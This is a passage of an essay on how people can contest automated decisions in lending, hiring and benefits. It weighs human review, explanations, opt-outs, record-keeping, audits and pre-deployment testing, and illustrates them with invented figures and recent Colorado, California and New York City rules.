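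This matters for the claim that human review is more robust than explanation. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 people a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of those 1,000, 10% ask for a review if explanations are useful and 2% if they are useless. Attentive reviewers correct half of the wrong refusals they see, and deferential reviewers correct 5%. The lender could review refusals only on request or review all of them automatically.

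| Wrong refusals corrected | Useful explanations | Useless explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Review on request, attentive reviewers | 50 | 10 |
| Review on request, deferential reviewers | 5 | 1 |
| Automatic review, attentive reviewers | 500 | 500 |
| Automatic review, deferential reviewers | 50 | 50 |

Automatic review corrects the same number of wrong refusals however well explanations work, but bad reviewers reduce that number by 90%. It is also expensive, since 20,000 reviews at 15 minutes each take 5,000 hours. If reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of the 19,000 correct refusals, the lender also makes 380 loans it should have refused. A lender might sensibly limit automatic review to applicants close to the cut-off or to those with the most to lose.

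Since so much depends on the reviewers, someone should measure how well they do. Under Colorado's adopted rules, as Staney describes them, an employer can cite a decision that went against the AI's output as evidence that a manager's judgement was independent. Such a decision is some evidence of independence, but a manager who overrode the system at random would also make many of them. A better test would mix files containing known mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary work, then count how many mistakes they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn.

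### Opting out in California

A business covered by California's rules must let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The rules do not mention correcting the data behind an automated decision, although the state's privacy law gives people a general right to correct their personal information.

An applicant who opts out never has to challenge the system's decision, because the system does not make one. But she has to choose in advance and is unlikely to know which process is more accurate. Suppose the system refuses 5% of the people who would repay a loan, and loan officers working alone refuse 8%. The average applicant would be worse off opting out, while someone with an unusual career that the model handles badly might be better off. The woman with the stranger's debt on her file might gain nothing, since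 the loan officer would probably read the same credit report.

The rules contain an exception for admissions and hiring. A business need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the system only to assess someone's ability to perform, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. In effect, the applicant gives up an individual right in exchange for a system that works. That could be a good exchange, because a valid test helps everyone who takes it, including people who would never have appealed, but not if only the employer ever checks whether the test is valid.

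### Records and audits

Reviewers and auditors cannot do much without records. Colorado's act requires deployers to keep, for three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied, which may include the version of the system they used. The August draft also required a file on each human review, with the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the available evidence and a written justification. Applicants would have little use for most of this, but an expert could use it to find, for example, that one reviewer had confirmed 300 refusals in an afternoon.

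An audit can find mistakes that no affected person has reported. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 automated accusations and found no fraud in 93% of them. Clearer explanations would have done little to help claimants who missed the agency's messages because they no longer checked their online accounts. But the state carried out this review only after lawsuits had begun and many people had already paid penalties, so audits have to be routine to catch such mistakes in time.

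To check its refusals, a lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Auditors can also ask a random sample of applicants whether the data in their files is correct. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 400 should contain about 20 wrong ones, which would let auditors estimate the error rate at roughly 3% to 7%. They would learn almost nothing from the same sample about a group that makes up 2% of applicants, since it would include only about eight of them. An auditor concerned about that group has to sample it separately.

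A duty to carry out audits also needs enforcement. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers have considerable freedom to decide that their tools fall outside the law, which makes it a weak safeguard but also means that the missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke it.

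Legislators have become less keen on such duties. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a shift among states from bias audits to transparency requirements, which Colorado's new law is helping to drive. Davis Polk notes that the new act omits its predecessor's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Businesses had good reasons to complain about the paperwork, but the change moves the work of catching mistakes from organisations that hold the evidence to individuals who may not recognise a mistake or have time to pursue it.

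Colorado's regulator is also poorly equipped to compensate for this. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature assumed the Department of Law would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee for this work and gave it $46,190, which would pay for very few audits.

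### Proof of performance before use

Green's alternative to human oversight is to stop a bad system before it makes any decisions. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans to rely on works. The public can then review this justification, and the agency may adopt the system only if it is approved through a democratic process.

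To meet this standard, a benefits office would have to test caseworkers with the system, including on cases where the system is wrong, and compare their decisions with those of caseworkers working alone. Promising that a caseworker would check every output would not be enough. The Joint Research Centre's experiment could be a model for part of that test. An office that got the same result would have to fix the system's bias, because it could not claim that its staff would catch it.

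Preventing errors can help many more people than correcting them. Suppose a test before use leads the lender to improve its model, so that it wrongly refuses 800 people a year instead of 1,000. This spares 200 people a wrong refusal without requiring them to read an explanation, recognise an error or dispute a decision. In the first invented example, the explanation led to 20 corrections per 1,000 wrong refusals.

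Green's proposal is open to fair objections. If caseworkers make fewer mistakes with the system than without it, people get worse decisions while testing and public debate delay its use. An agency that wants the system may design an easy test. Approval would also have to lapse after major changes to the model or the mix of applicants. Green wrote about government agencies, and a private lender has no public process through which people could approve its model. A financial regulator could still require the same evidence, much as the Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices.

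Even a well-tested system will wrongly refuse some people. A test that finds a 4% error rate does not identify the people who were wrongly refused, so they still need a way to get the decisions about them corrected.

### Whether people can contest a decision without an explanation

Many legal scholars think that a right to contest a decision means little if people cannot see the reasons for it. Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that automated government systems were denying people proper notice of why they had lost benefits. She said agencies should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision so that they could give that notice. The EU Court of Justice assumed something similar in Dun & Bradstreet. Thornhill adds in a comment that the factors behind a system's output are different from an institution's reasons for acting on it, and that someone may want to challenge either.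 For example, an applicant might accept that her score is 41 but still object to the bank refusing everyone below 50.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that relying on individuals to use explanations asks too much of them, because most lack the time, money and expertise. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information looks like a remedy but leaves people no better off. They put more hope in impact assessments, certification and better design. The figures on health insurance appeals support their worry, since most people did not appeal even though appeals often succeeded.

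Auditors and applicants are able to catch different kinds of mistake. An auditor with full access to a bank's model can discover that it penalises people who have moved house recently, which no single applicant could see. But if a stranger's debt has been recorded in a woman's file, the auditor might not notice, because everything in the file is consistent. The woman is the person most likely to know that the debt isn't hers. Giving either auditors or applicants the whole burden of finding mistakes would leave one of these problems uncorrected.

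She and the expert therefore need different documents. Hers should be short and should state the facts that counted against her, such as "one unpaid debt of $1,200, reported by this agency", with a simple way to dispute them. The expert's should contain the model version, every input, the score, the cut-off and the reviewer's notes, so that someone can rerun the decision with the debt removed. In the expert's file, she would struggle to find the one line she could use, and the expert could not check from her letter alone whether the stated reason was the real one.
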